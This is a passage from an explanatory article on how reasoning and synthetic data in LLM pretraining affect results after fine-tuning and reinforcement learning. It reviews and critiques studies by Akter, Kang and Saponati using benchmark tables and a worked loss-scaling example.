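|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 29.9 |
| OpenThoughts only | 55.0 | 37.3 |
| Large, varied set with mostly short answers | 64.1 | 46.7 |
| Both sets | 64.1 | 51.0 |

(The second average is lower because it includes harder tests.)

After pretraining, adding OpenThoughts to the varied set seemed to have made no difference. After fine-tuning, the model trained on both sets outscored the model trained on the varied set alone on all nine tests, by 4 points on average. On MATH-500, it had trailed by 59.6 to 68.4 before fine-tuning and led by 90.9 to 87.5 afterwards. A developer who compared the two models straight after pretraining would have had no reason to include OpenThoughts, and the mathematics scores would have given some reason to leave it out.

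Akter and colleagues describe this as a latent effect of high-quality data. But all four models were fine-tuned on OpenThoughts, which some of them had already seen in pretraining. Those models may have benefited from repetition, or from already knowing the format. Fine-tuning all four on long traces that none of them had seen would separate these explanations. The arm with OpenThoughts alone is also a poor test of quality against variety. With examples averaging over 10,000 tokens, the dataset has at least 12 billion tokens, so filling 200 billion tokens of pretraining with it would have taken about 15 passes.

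The researchers also tested whether the model without reasoning data could catch up through more fine-tuning. Doubling its fine-tuning data raised its average to 34.0, still below the 37.3 of the weakest of the other models. They conclude that fine-tuning can't compensate for weak pretraining, but the result shows only that doubling the data was not enough. The original fine-tuning used 4.8 million examples, or about 50 billion tokens if each example had 10,000, so doubling added about another 50 billion. That is far less than the 200 billion tokens of reasoning data that the other models had in pretraining.

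Finally, Akter and colleagues applied the same reinforcement learning to the model with both kinds of reasoning data and the model with neither. The first averaged 56.7 and the second 37.9. On AIME 2024, they scored 45.2 and 12.3. According to the paper, the advantage widens at every stage of later training, but in its own tables the lead on the same eight tests fell from 20.8 points after fine-tuning to 18.7 after reinforcement learning.

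Four tests appear at all three stages, and they behave quite differently. The table gives the lead of the model with both kinds of reasoning data, in points:

| Test | After pretraining | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 25.4 | 11.6 | 9.2 |
| MATH-500 | 25.0 | 21.0 | 15.1 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 3.8 | 21.4 | 31.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 11.0 | 16.1 | 20.2 |

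In mathematics, later training closed part of the gap. On GSM8K this was partly because the leading model was already above 90%. The lead grew on both sets of exam questions, but for different reasons. On MMLU-Pro, more than half of the final lead was already there after pretraining. The rest came later, as the leading model rose from 43.6 to 56.9 and the other from 32.6 to 36.7. On MMLU, most of the lead appeared during later training. The leading model went from 65.4 to 73.5 and then 72.9, while the other fell from 61.7 to 52.1 and then 41.1. Much of the hidden benefit on MMLU was therefore protection against harm from the later training. This is useful to a developer who plans to use the same training recipe, but the benefit could be much smaller with a recipe that does less harm.

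The choice of fine-tuning data made a large difference too. The three models with reasoning data in pretraining averaged 45.0 after fine-tuning on OpenThoughts and 31.5 after fine-tuning on the large, varied set. The second score is barely above the 29.9 of the model that had no reasoning data until it was fine-tuned on OpenThoughts. An unsuitable later stage can therefore hide or undo most of the benefit of earlier data.

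### Judging pretraining text by its loss

Testing every candidate pretraining dataset through later training is expensive, so researchers often judge the data by validation loss, the average prediction error on text the model hasn't seen. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) used this measure to compare more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters, trained on up to 200 billion tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model produced the synthetic text by rephrasing web pages or writing new textbook-style material.

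Rephrased text alone was no better than ordinary web text, and textbook-style text alone was clearly worse. But with large amounts of data, training on a mixture of one third rephrased and two thirds ordinary text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than training on ordinary text alone. The best share of rephrased text was usually around 30%. Text generated by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model worked better than text from a 3-billion one, but using a 70-billion one brought no further improvement.

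A speed-up of this size can come from a small difference in loss. For a model of fixed size, Kang and colleagues fitted the loss after *D* tokens with

$$\text{loss}(D) = \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E, \qquad \text{so} \qquad D = \left(\frac{B}{\text{loss} - E}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

*E* is the level that the loss approaches with unlimited data, and *B* and *β* determine how quickly. Suppose that *β* is 0.3, that *B* is the same for both datasets, and that *E* is 2.08 for ordinary text and 2.00 for the mixture. Reaching a loss of 2.20 then takes (0.20/0.12)^(1/0.3), or about 5.5, times as many tokens of ordinary text as of the mixture. With these invented numbers, a difference of 0.08 in *E* is enough for a fivefold speed-up.

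A model can reach a low loss without being able to use what it has read, as Allen-Zhu and Li found when they trained models on a single version of each biography. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they relied heavily on loss, and they did not test their models after further training. Their best mixture may therefore not be the best preparation for fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

A more recent experiment measured performance on maths problems instead of loss and also found that rewritten text could reduce the training needed. Saponati (2026), in *building a cognitive core 1*, pretrained models of 0.8 billion parameters on a maths collection or on one of three rewritten versions of it. The models trained on rewritten text matched the final score of the model trained on the original with about 3 to 6 times fewer tokens on GSM8K and 2.5 times fewer on MATH-500. Another 0.8-billion-parameter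 model did the rewriting, so the benefit didn't depend on a large teacher. Most of the additional correct answers were to questions that the model trained on the original text got wrong even under lenient marking, so answer format is unlikely to explain the improvement.

Saponati also tested the models only straight after pretraining, but varied the number of worked examples in the prompt. The models trained on rewritten text gained more from these examples than the original model did, so a test without examples would have understated their advantage. Adding worked examples takes far less compute than another stage of training and can reveal some of a hidden benefit, but it can't show whether the advantage would survive fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.
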